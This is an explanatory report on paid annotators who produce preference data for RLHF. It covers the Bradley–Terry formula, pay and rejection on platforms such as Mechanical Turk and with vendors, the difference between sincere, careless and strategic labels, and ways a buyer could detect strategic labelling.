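# Strategic Rating by Paid Annotators and Its Effect on Preference Data

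## How paid annotators produce preference data

Preference data record which of two answers from an AI model a person judged better. AI companies use them to train chatbots in qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or how much detail a question deserves. Most of the people who make these judgments are paid. The companies call them raters, trainers or crowd workers, while researchers mostly call them annotators. The buyer is the company or researcher who pays for the judgments.

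The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Engineers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The last step depends on annotators having reported what they thought, and whether they did is as much a question about pay and supervision as about machine learning. There is little direct evidence on whether annotators report their preferences honestly. Most of what economists and computer scientists know comes from online marketplaces and from small paid tasks unrelated to chatbots.

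### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and the company has its model write two answers. Answer A explains in two sentences that air pressure is lower at altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta cooks more slowly. Answer B gives the same reason in five tidy paragraphs with headings, then wrongly adds that extra salt makes up the difference. The salt a cook would use raises the boiling point by only a fraction of a degree.

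An annotator sees a prompt, two answers and some instructions about what counts as better. Depending on how much time she has, she may check factual claims in the answers before she selects one.

An annotator's choice between two answers becomes one line in a dataset. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents this line as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is the label, which is 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. The line does not record the annotator's reasons or confidence. Some data buyers also collect rankings of several answers, numerical ratings or written critiques, but according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairwise choices remain common because they are simple and fit easily into statistical models of choice.

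The reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and answer. It is trained until the answers that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Then the language model answers a large number of new prompts, and the reward model scores these answers without an annotator needing to look at them. The training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The annotator's choice on the pasta question therefore affects the language model only through what the reward model learns from it and from other comparisons in the dataset. The reward model might learn to prefer the answer without the error, or it might just learn to prefer the shorter one.

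Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the same pairs without a reward model and depends just as much on the labels.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A and exp for the exponential function:

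P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance of being preferred if the gap is one point, 88% if it is two, and 95% if it is three. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

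Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no probability, so the comparisons carry no information about whether both answers were bad. Surprising labels also change the scores more than expected ones do. If A already scores two points above B, a recorded choice of B moves the scores about seven times as much as a recorded choice of A would (0.88 against 0.12).

The formula also assumes that each answer has one score, the same for every annotator. An annotator's choice depends on the gap between the scores and on chance, which matters most when the scores are close. The formula has no term for her pay, the time she had, or who would check her work. According to Liu and colleagues, it assumes that a label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, so if 70% of people would prefer A, an annotator's label will be A with probability 0.7. They think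 the field has built its reward models on this assumption largely without noticing it. They also cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but there is no true label to compare against, so part of that noise may be honest disagreement.

Few people who use the formula take it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation to a messier process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the labels as judgements that people make under instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference. The result is a single score whose meaning depends on whom the buyer sampled and how the engineers fitted the model.

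A crude formula can still be useful if annotators make only occasional random errors, because these mostly shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. Errors that all lean in the same direction can change the order, and annotators' working conditions could plausibly produce them.

### Who does the work, and what it pays

The open microtask platform is the oldest of the current arrangements. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, a buyer (called a "requester") posts a batch of small tasks with a price on each, and anyone who meets the buyer's conditions can take them. Buyers and workers rarely know each other. A researcher can set up an experiment there in an afternoon, which is one reason so much of the evidence on annotators' incentives comes from such platforms.

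Large AI companies also rely on workers employed by outside firms, called vendors. Google's raters at the vendor GlobalLogic are the best-documented case. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, put their number at about 1,400, all in the United States, after hundreds of layoffs earlier that year. Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work. Some raters had come through staffing agencies and, after the agency's cut, took home around two-thirds of what their colleagues earned. An organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten vendors; the company does not publish a figure. Pay elsewhere can be far lower. A 2023 Time investigation, cited by Fraizer, found that OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors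 less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content. The American union CWA describes data work as passing through long chains of suppliers and platforms, so an annotator may be several companies away from the engineers who use her labels.

Since about 2024, the growth in paid annotation has been in hired experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for companies such as OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Advertised rates go up to $400 an hour, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering to attorneys.

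Advertised rates are a poor guide to earnings. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour in early December 2026. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages roughly $133 per contractor per day, or less than three hours' work at the job board's median rate. Many contractors may earn well under $50 an hour, but it is more likely that many get only a few hours of work.

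Experiences of annotation work vary a good deal, even among journalists. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a graduate who labelled AI-generated videos for Meta and another who spent six months on a contract at xAI both said the work paid better than journalism. A freelancer in India, whom Invisible Technologies paid by the task, said it paid worse and that competing for assignments was exhausting.

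### Pay, checks and rejection

Vendors often set a time for each task even when they pay annotators by the hour. The sociologist Antonio Casilli quotes the Guardian's reporting on a GlobalLogic rater whose time limit was cut from 30 minutes a task to 15 (*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, casilli.fr, 2025). In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes more, and she came to doubt the quality of her work.

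Under pay per task, the annotator earns a fixed sum for each item, so her hourly income depends on her speed. A buyer can add a bonus to either scheme. It may be a lump sum for anyone whose measured quality clears a threshold, or an amount that rises steadily with measured quality. Both kinds of bonus rely on measured quality because the buyer cannot see how carefully the annotator read.

*Rejection* is a buyer's refusal to accept a piece of submitted work. On Mechanical Turk, the annotator then gets nothing for the work, and the rejection stays on her record. Her *approval rate* is the share of her past submissions that buyers accepted, and many buyers use it to decide who may take their tasks, often with a cut-off at 95%. An annotator with 96 approvals out of 100 falls to 94.1% after two more rejections. She then needs 18 approvals in a row, from buyers with a lower cut-off, to get back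 to 95%. A rejection can therefore cost her much more than the few cents the task would have paid.

Buyers need a way to decide which work to reject. One method is the *gold question*, a test item with a known answer that the buyer mixes in with the ordinary work so that the annotator cannot tell which items are tests. This suits a task like spotting the cat in a photograph, but it suits preferences less well because, as Liu and colleagues point out, two annotators may legitimately prefer different answers and there is typically no true label. Somebody therefore has to choose the "known" answer. If the person who set the pasta question as a gold item liked the fuller explanation and missed the mistake about salt, an annotator who caught the mistake fails the test.

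The other common check is review by a person. Liu and colleagues call inspection by experts the "natural workhorse" of quality control in the industry. Larger projects use a *review chain*. A reviewer approves the annotator's work, corrects it or sends it back. A more senior reviewer then checks a sample of those decisions, and the buyer may inspect a sample of the final output. The reviewer is often another contractor with slightly better terms and their own targets, but can also be a program. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic planned to make low-level leaders oversee performance reviews, and that content moderators there had to maintain 97% accuracy while the company forbade them to ask each other too many questions.

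For hourly contractors, losing the work altogether is a bigger risk of a bad review than losing an hour's pay, which rarely happens. Annotators on several platforms report that their access stopped, and some of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI tools on the tasks, according to 404 Media reporting cited by Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*.

### What human comparisons are still for

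When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, training a model after its initial training on text mostly meant RLHF. Lambert now lists it as one of three parts. Engineers first fine-tune the model on example answers, which teaches it format and basic instruction-following. Preference training comes next and mostly shapes style and other subtle qualities. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. Developers don't need to pay people to compare answers that a program can check.

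For the many tasks that have no such check, the companies have been looking for substitutes for the plain comparison. One is the rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. Many of the expensive experts now spend their time writing rubrics. A person or another language model can grade answers against the rubric, and an AI judge can also compare two answers without one. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels.

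These substitutes require fewer human clicks but still rely on people. A contractor writes the rubric, and a reviewer checks it. An AI judge may have learned from human ratings. According to a WIRED report that Slashdot excerpted in 2025, internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system that would rate Google's answers automatically and eventually replace them. People also still compare responses directly. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists "preference selection" first among the jobs that workers on data platforms do for its models, ahead of safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It is hard to tell from public documents how much of a current model's training still depends on human comparisons. The share is probably smaller than in 2023 and concentrated in the questions of taste and judgement where nobody can check the label afterwards.

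The Bradley–Terry formula treats an annotator's label as a report of which answer she prefers. But the buyer pays her for a label that passes, meaning one that agrees with the gold answer, gets past the reviewer and arrives before the timer runs out. Often the label that reports her preference also passes. But suppose she thinks A is better and has noticed that her reviewer tends to side with the longer answer, which is B. If she clicks B, the dataset records the same entry as if she had preferred B, and the reward model learns the same thing from it. The effect on the dataset depends on how often annotators face this choice and which label they pick.

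## Sincere, careless and strategic labels

An annotator who prefers A but clicks B because her reviewer likes long answers has given a *strategic label*, one chosen for its expected consequences for her instead of by her judgement. If she had clicked A, she would have given a *sincere label*, which reports her considered judgement on the question the buyer asked. A *careless label* is one she gives without forming a judgement, to save effort.

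These definitions describe how an annotator arrived at a label, so a sincere label can still reflect poor judgment, and a strategic one can happen to pick the better answer. Being paid doesn't make an annotator's labels strategic. If she reads closely to keep her job, she is still reporting what she thinks. The useful test is whether she would have picked the same answer if nothing had depended on which one she picked.

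Careless and strategic labels both serve the annotator's interests, but a careless annotator doesn't mind which answer she clicks as long as it is quick. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) describes crowd workers who guess at random and others who give the same answer whatever the task, and notes that some are bots. Liu and colleagues model inattention in preference data as a coin flip. An annotator who always clicks the longer answer without reading it, because reviewers rarely reject it, is harder to classify. She saves effort, but her labels are strategic because she cares which answer she gives and would switch to the shorter one if she heard that the reviewers' taste had changed.

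### What the annotator may want

The most obvious motive for strategic labeling is to get the work accepted. Economists have studied a version of this problem in ordinary firms. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model with a boss who wants to know some number but has only a rough estimate of it. An employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the employee does well to spend effort finding out what the boss thinks.

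A preference annotator is in much the same position, because no true label becomes available later. The annotator may earn more by spending an hour learning the reviewer's tastes than by spending it reading carefully. In the model, the boss should hide his opinion until the employee has reported. A vendor that sends annotators the reviewer's reasons for each rejection does the opposite, although annotators also need that feedback to learn the guidelines. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to avoid incentive pay altogether, so that workers still have a reason to be honest.

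Annotators can also label strategically to match other annotators rather than a boss. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example involving a product that most people like. A rater who has had a bad experience with it still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater will report a good one. If her pay depends only on matching that report, she will report a good experience too.

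Miller and colleagues also mention raters who want to be nice, fear retaliation or care how others will see them. The wish to spare or please someone probably matters less when a rater compares two answers from a model, since neither answer has feelings or can retaliate. It matters more further up the review chain, where a reviewer might approve a colleague's poor comparison to avoid an argument, letting a label she would privately reject into the dataset.

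Finally, an annotator may want to steer the trained model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) define this motive formally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each labeller has her own scores for the possible answers, and a truthful labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with those scores. A strategic labeller answers as though she had different scores, which she picks for their effect on the final model. For example, she might exaggerate a mild dislike of hedging. The definition applies to her whole pattern of answers, because even a truthful labeller will sometimes choose the answer she scores lower.

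Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition doesn't mention wages, so someone who merely copies her reviewer isn't misreporting in their sense. They also distinguish strategic labelling from adversarial corruption. Researchers who study corruption assume that somebody has tampered with a share of the data, and they look for training methods that can withstand it. A strategic labeller would tell the truth if it served her better, so a buyer may be able to change her behaviour by changing the rules.

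Annotators who want their labels accepted have a reason to match what the reviewer already believes. This can conflict with wanting to steer the model, which may mean disagreeing with the reviewer and risking a rejection.

### What can look like strategy

Honest disagreement is easy to mistake for misreporting. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked 20 annotators whether they personally felt that each of the same 200 Twitter posts was hateful. The annotators agreed 74% of the time on average, but much of that agreement could have come from chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20. The disagreement apparently reflected the annotators' personal views, which the researchers had asked for. A buyer who sees similar figures in a preference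 dataset can't infer that anyone is being dishonest.

Unconscious bias also produces sincere labels. An annotator may be swayed by tidy headings without realising it and report her preference in good faith. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that some biases come from working conditions. They suggest that annotators under sustained stress start to favour different answers. If a whole team works under the same conditions, its labels may all shift in one direction, and adding more annotators from that team won't average the shift away. From outside, this would look a lot like strategy because in both cases the labels follow working conditions, but the stressed annotator is reporting what she thinks at the time. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content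 moderation and safety labelling, with much less from people who compare answers.

Random error in ratings comes from misclicks and, often, from unstable judgement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had rated the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator saw the greeting "Hello" with the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to *non-attitudes*, a survey research term for answers that people give without having an opinion. Another 14 looked like preferences constructed on the spot. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good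 role model, which a reasonable person could find balanced one day and evasive the next.

The sorting relied heavily on each exchange's topic, so the shares are only a rough guide. But the examples show that a person can try to answer honestly and have almost nothing to report. If she considered the question and gave the view she reached, the label is sincere, even if a reward model can learn little from it.

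Inconsistent ratings also do not always cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Labels that lean in one direction are therefore weak evidence that annotators are rating strategically.

### A small model of the choice

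Suppose that a reviewer checks every label and accepts it only if she would have chosen the same answer. Let q be the chance, as the annotator sees it, that the reviewer agrees with her sincere answer. An accepted label pays w. A rejected one pays nothing and costs her L in future work, perhaps because her approval rate falls below a buyer's cut-off. There are only two answers, so the other one passes whenever the sincere one fails. Her expected earnings are:

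Sincere answer: qw − (1 − q)L

Other answer: (1 − q)w − qL

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gain from switching:

(1 − 2q)(w + L)

If q = 0.3, w = $0.50 and L = $2.00, the sincere answer has an expected value of −$1.25 and the other answer −$0.25, so switching gains her $1.00. She will report sincerely only if honesty is worth more than a dollar to her on this item.

Eighty cents of that dollar come from L, the damage to her future work, and twenty from the fee. Raising the fee to w = $1.00 increases the gain from switching to $1.20, because she then has more to lose from a rejection. If the reviewer checks one label in ten and passes the rest automatically, the gain falls to 10 cents, but the annotator has less reason to read carefully.

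In this example, she loses money on average whichever answer she gives. If every label is checked, she needs an 80% chance of acceptance to break even, so she should skip the item if she can do so without a penalty. A dataset can lose a minority view this way without anyone misreporting it.

When q is exactly one half, switching gains her nothing, and above one half it costs her money. An annotator who shares her reviewer's tastes can therefore label sincerely without losing pay. Sincerity and pay conflict on items where she expects to be in the minority, and her sincere labels on those items would often have given the buyer new information.

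How much annotators value honesty is an empirical question. In laboratory experiments where people can lie for money about something like the roll of a die, they give up about three-quarters of the possible gain on average. That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to annotation, because people know what they rolled, while an annotator torn between two answers can talk herself into preferring the safe one and never feel that she has lied.

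The model also treats the annotator's judgement as fixed. If a chemist rejects her label on a chemistry question, she may conclude that she was wrong and answer differently next time. Her new answer is sincere because she has learned from the correction. It would be strategic only if she still thought the chemist was mistaken.

### Hard cases

An annotator can label sincerely under guidelines she disagrees with. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* describes a training document that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was still using in early 2025 for the annotators of its chatbot Grok. According to the document, the answer to whether white people can be affected by racism should be "a hard yes". A reply that described the impact of racism on marginalised groups was marked as a violation. Suppose an annotator thinks the reply was fine but marks it as a violation anyway. If the question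 is whether the reply fits xAI's principles, her label is sincere, even though it may look like misreporting, because it is her honest judgement on the question asked.

A label that differs from the annotator's own opinion may also be what the buyer wants. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that buyers use annotators in different roles, usually without saying which. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the model should behave. In the first role, an annotator's private opinion doesn't matter, and a question such as "Which best fits company policy?" makes this clear. Google likewise tells its search raters, in its handbook *General Guidelines* (2025),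 to leave out their personal opinions, religious beliefs and political views.

Detailed guidelines can get annotators to apply a common standard. Röttger and colleagues gave a second group of 20 annotators the same 200 posts with detailed criteria for hate speech, and kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.78. A third group, asked the same question about criteria but given only a short definition, reached 0.15. A company that wants its model to behave consistently has good reason to pay annotators to follow detailed guidelines. One of the workers who spoke to Business Insider called the xAI job "very normal work". People who object to xAI's principles disagree with the company, which gives them no reason to doubt the annotators' honesty. But xAI couldn't use the labels as evidence that people prefer the answers its guidelines favor.

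The same behaviour becomes strategic if the buyer asks "Which answer do you prefer?" and then marks the annotator against the designers' own choices. Coyne observes that tests of this kind belong to the extension role. When the question is about personal preference, they give the annotator a reason to report the designers' view as her own. Annotators who suspect that they are being screened for their views could also have a reason to give safe answers, even to open questions. One xAI worker, for example, believed that the training process was meant to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs.

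An annotator might pick the longer of two answers because it is easier to defend. If the project requires a sentence of justification, "covers more of the question" may get past reviewers more easily than "says enough and stops". Her label is strategic if she thinks the short answer is better, even if every word of her justification is true. It is sincere if she takes the extra coverage as a sign of quality. In an intermediate case, she finds the two answers equally good and lets ease of defence break the tie. That label is also strategic, because she chose it for its consequences. On a single item this does little harm, because she had no preference to hide. But if a thousand annotators break their ties in the same way, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

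The last case is an annotator who reports what she thinks most people would prefer when the question doesn't say whose preference counts. "Which answer is better?" could mean better for her, for the user who wrote the prompt or for users in general. Her label is sincere if she honestly takes the question to be about users in general, and strategic if she adopts that reading because the majority's answer is most likely to pass review. A question can also ask explicitly for evidence about other people's views, as in Coyne's example of asking whether most people would find an output offensive.

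Annotators can damage the data even when they sincerely try to choose what the majority wants. If 70% of people prefer A to B and annotators each report their own preference, the Bradley–Terry formula will put A's score about 0.85 points above B's. If they all correctly guess what the majority wants, every label will favour A, and the data will contain no sign of the 30% who prefer B. Fitting the formula to these labels pushes the scores as far apart as the training allows.

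### How to find out

A label alone rarely shows why an annotator chose it. An annotator who chooses the longer answer 80% of the time may like detail, be swayed by length without knowing it, be using a shortcut, or be trying to please her reviewer. Carelessness sometimes leaves traces, such as hours of identical answers, but *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* treats random guessing as harder to detect and completion time as only a supporting clue. Strategic labels can be even harder to detect, because an annotator who has learned her reviewer's tastes will agree with the reviewer and answer consistently. On the usual measures, she may rank among the best annotators on the project.

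To learn more, a buyer has to change the stakes of an answer, and the cleanest way is to vary them at random. Political scientists have done this with surveys, where Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the two sides believed different things or were expressing support for their party. In two experiments, some participants received small payments for correct answers. On questions where the parties otherwise differed, the payments reduced the gap by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013). The second experiment also included payments for answering "don't know". A good part of the apparent disagreement seems to have been support for a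 party rather than belief, although some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers would count as correct.

A buyer of preference data can't pay for correct answers in this way, but could tell a random half of annotators that rejections on today's batch won't affect their record, which sets L to zero in the model. If annotators have been choosing long answers to please reviewers known to favour them, the half with lower stakes should choose long answers less often. But lower stakes may also make people careless, which would make their choices more random and bring them closer to an even split. The clearest sign of strategy would therefore be a move past an even split, from favouring long answers to favouring short ones.

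The buyer could also compare private answers with visible ones, showing some labels to the reviewer under the annotator's name and collecting others anonymously, again choosing at random. The study of Boomerang, a rating system for a crowdsourcing platform, used a private forced choice to check the ratings people gave each other. This kind of test depends on trust, because an annotator who suspects that the vendor can trace her "anonymous" answers will give the same answers she would give under her name.

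The buyer can also ask an annotator the same questions again when nothing depends on her answers, for instance after the project has ended and she has received her final payment. A changed answer proves little by itself. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical exchanges, and about 20% of the pairs differed by 15 points or more. The buyer therefore needs a comparison group that repeats the task with the usual stakes. If 12% of that group's choices change, and 30% change among people with nothing at stake, strategy might explain the difference of 18 percentage points. That explanation would be more convincing if most of the extra changes went against the reviewer's known taste. The test won't detect an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the buyer meant "kind", because she gives the same sincere answer to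 the wrong question each time.

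## Fear of rejection and of losing work

The argument that fear distorts labels has four steps: rejection harms the annotator, she knows this, she can guess which labels a reviewer will reject, and she therefore sometimes gives the label she expects to pass even though she believes the other one is right. Researchers have documented the first two steps well, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk. There is much less evidence for the last step, and nearly all of it comes from interviews.

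### What a rejection costs

When a buyer on Mechanical Turk rejects an annotator's work, the annotator loses the fee and her approval rate falls, but the buyer may keep the work. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers about Amazon's terms for the platform. Of these, 437 dealt with rejection, partly because two of the eight discussion topics were about rejected work. In the other six topics, which included tax and late payment, 18% of comments still mentioned rejection.

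The workers accepted rejections for sloppy work but resented those caused by the buyer's own mistakes. One buyer, for example, rejected a worker's survey for skipping the translation part when the survey had none. Buyers often did not explain rejections or answer messages about them, and Amazon does not mediate disputes.

Many buyers also require a minimum number of approved tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that 5,000 was a common threshold. Workers on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to reach it, with a median of 2.25 months. At 20 hours a week, the median comes to almost 200 hours of work, a rough estimate based on a handful of forum posts. Tasks with such a requirement paid a median of $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for workers on the platform overall.

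These figures imply about 140 seconds per task. If buyers demand a 99% approval rate, an annotator needs 99 approvals to make up for each rejection, which takes nearly four hours. With a 95% cut-off she needs 19, which takes about 45 minutes. But this matters only to someone close to the cut-off. A worker with 5,000 approvals and no rejections can have 50 tasks rejected and stay above 99%, whereas a newcomer with 200 approvals can have only two rejected. If fear does change labels, it should change newcomers' labels most.

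A worker can receive 50 rejections in one afternoon through a *mass rejection*, in which a buyer rejects everything submitted for a task, whatever its quality. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes buyers who see from the first results that their instructions were poor, then revise the task and refuse to pay for the first attempt. Turkopticon, a group that runs a site where workers review buyers, protested the rejection of a batch of more than 75,000 simple choice tasks in its *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*. Workers thought the batch was safe because the buyer had a 99% approval rate. The buyer rejected all of it, and by the next day the approval rate had fallen to 5%.

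Annotators who work for a vendor risk suspension or dismissal instead. The most recent evidence is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which campaigns on behalf of these workers. It reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, carried out between April and July 2025. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those workers were not paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified breach of the guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template reply, and access returned only when a manager stepped in.

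The respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who train chatbots. A broken rule or an automatic flag can also lead to a suspension, so the 31% shows how insecure the work is, not how often reviewers punish an honest opinion.

Losing annotation work does more harm where there is little other work. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. The Venezuelan workers earned around $20 a week, when the minimum wage there was about $1 a month. The platforms paid workers only once they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12, and a worker who lost her account before then lost the money too. One woman with diabetes paid for her insulin with this income.

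### Can annotators tell what will fail?

Annotators are well aware of these consequences. Kummerfeld quotes a pinned thread on a forum for Mechanical Turk workers that advises newcomers to concentrate on "approval milestones rather than $$$" for their first 1,000 tasks. Huynh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of workers use such forums. Amazon's guide for buyers, as quoted by Turkopticon, warns that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating".

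The argument requires annotators to be able to predict a rejection, and it is much less clear that they can. An annotator can protect herself by changing her label only if the rejection depends on the label and she knows how. Mass rejections don't depend on individual labels, so the people who worked on that batch of 75,000 could not have avoided rejection by answering differently. The same is true of rejections caused by broken forms and lost completion codes.

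The standards that vendors' workers must meet are often unclear to them. When AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers whether their employer had clearly stated the measures they had to meet to stay in good standing, 50% said these measures were somewhat unclear and 36% said they were very unclear. This is bad for the workers but might partly protect the data, because an annotator who can't tell which answer her reviewer favours gains nothing by changing hers.

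Other workers know a lot about which answers are accepted. On the Venezuelan platforms, workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish, partly because the instructions were in English or badly translated. In one guide to a hate speech task, its writer promised the tips they considered most important for avoiding a ban. Such guides can help workers understand the question, but they also show workers which answers are safe.

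Annotators may learn a reviewer's taste more easily in preference work than these examples suggest, since they often see corrections from the same few people. They may also be unable to dispute the reviewer's judgment. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about losing marks to a reviewer with no such expertise. The worker said the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". Managers discouraged appeals and advised completing more tasks to raise the average.

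### Fear changes which work people take

Workers' best-documented response to the risk of rejection is to avoid the task. Those in McInnis and colleagues' study stayed away from unfamiliar buyers, looked up others' experiences and preferred short, concrete tasks with obvious criteria. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of American workers on the same platform. The researchers discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. The remaining workers commonly said that a buyer's approval rate affected whether they started a task and how much effort they put into it.

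In Kummerfeld's experiment, people left tasks as well as saying that they would. Workers on Mechanical Turk can open a task and return it unfinished without harming their record. When the task was to judge the sentiment of ten short texts, 224 workers completed it and 30 returned it. In a harder task, workers had to use an unfamiliar interface to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a document, and 216 completed it while 657 returned it. Returns were most common in the groups that did the task best, which suggests that people who expected to do badly were dropping out. Some of them may have been protecting their approval rate, but others may have thought that 60 cents was too little for the work.

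Avoidance can distort preference data even if every label is sincere. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 30 prefer B, and half of those who prefer B leave the project after a run of rejections. The share of labels for B falls from 30% to about 18%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead over B grows from 0.85 to 1.54 points. The buyer would see more agreement among annotators and might well mistake this for better quality.

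Annotators who work for vendors often have less freedom to choose a buyer, though many can skip items. In the union's survey, more than 60% of workers with time targets said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because the time was too short. Either option lets them avoid a difficult comparison without answering it dishonestly.

### Does it change the answers they give?

There is some evidence that annotators adjust their answers to get past checks, but most of it concerns the form of the answer. One worker in McInnis and colleagues' study used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. In the 2023 survey, workers who faced a minimum response time said they did other things until it had passed. Padding like this could matter in preference work if reviewers judge written justifications by their length, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the wrong answer.

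The same survey found that nearly half of workers had lied on demographic questions. Some said they lied when they feared that a buyer would hold the information, such as their level of education, against them. These lies were clearly strategic, but workers told them to protect their privacy or their eligibility for work. Workers who lie for these reasons won't necessarily misreport which of two chatbot answers they prefer.

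Interviews come closer to showing strategic rating. A worker whom Miceli and Posada call Gonzalo labelled hateful posts for a platform in Venezuela. He said that the buyers had their own parameters and would mark his work as wrong if he called something hateful and they disagreed. He gave the example of a sentence demanding that Latinos be kicked out, which he thought a Latino would call hateful but the buyers would not. He expected the buyers to reject his own judgement and knew which label they would accept, but he didn't say which one he gave. If he was asked whether the post met the buyers' definition of hate speech, following that definition would also have been sincere.

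One of the 210 instruction documents that Miceli and Posada collected, apparently from a project for rating search results, included the sentence "We value your individual opinion and review each result". It also included a warning that the buyer would ban people who gave low-quality responses and would not pay them. An annotator with an unusual opinion has to decide whether the buyer would value it or treat it as a low-quality response.

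Miceli and Posada conclude that the fear of losing work makes people comply even with instructions that seem arbitrary. Their interviews support this, although they found the platform workers through online groups where workers discuss such problems. Their evidence is mostly about obeying instructions, which is different from giving false reports.

Annotators also defer to clients for reasons other than fear. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of observation at image-labelling companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. At the Argentine company, a team had to invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, and its quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. Miceli and colleagues describe the team as asking what the client would want, when it might have asked what the images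 contained.

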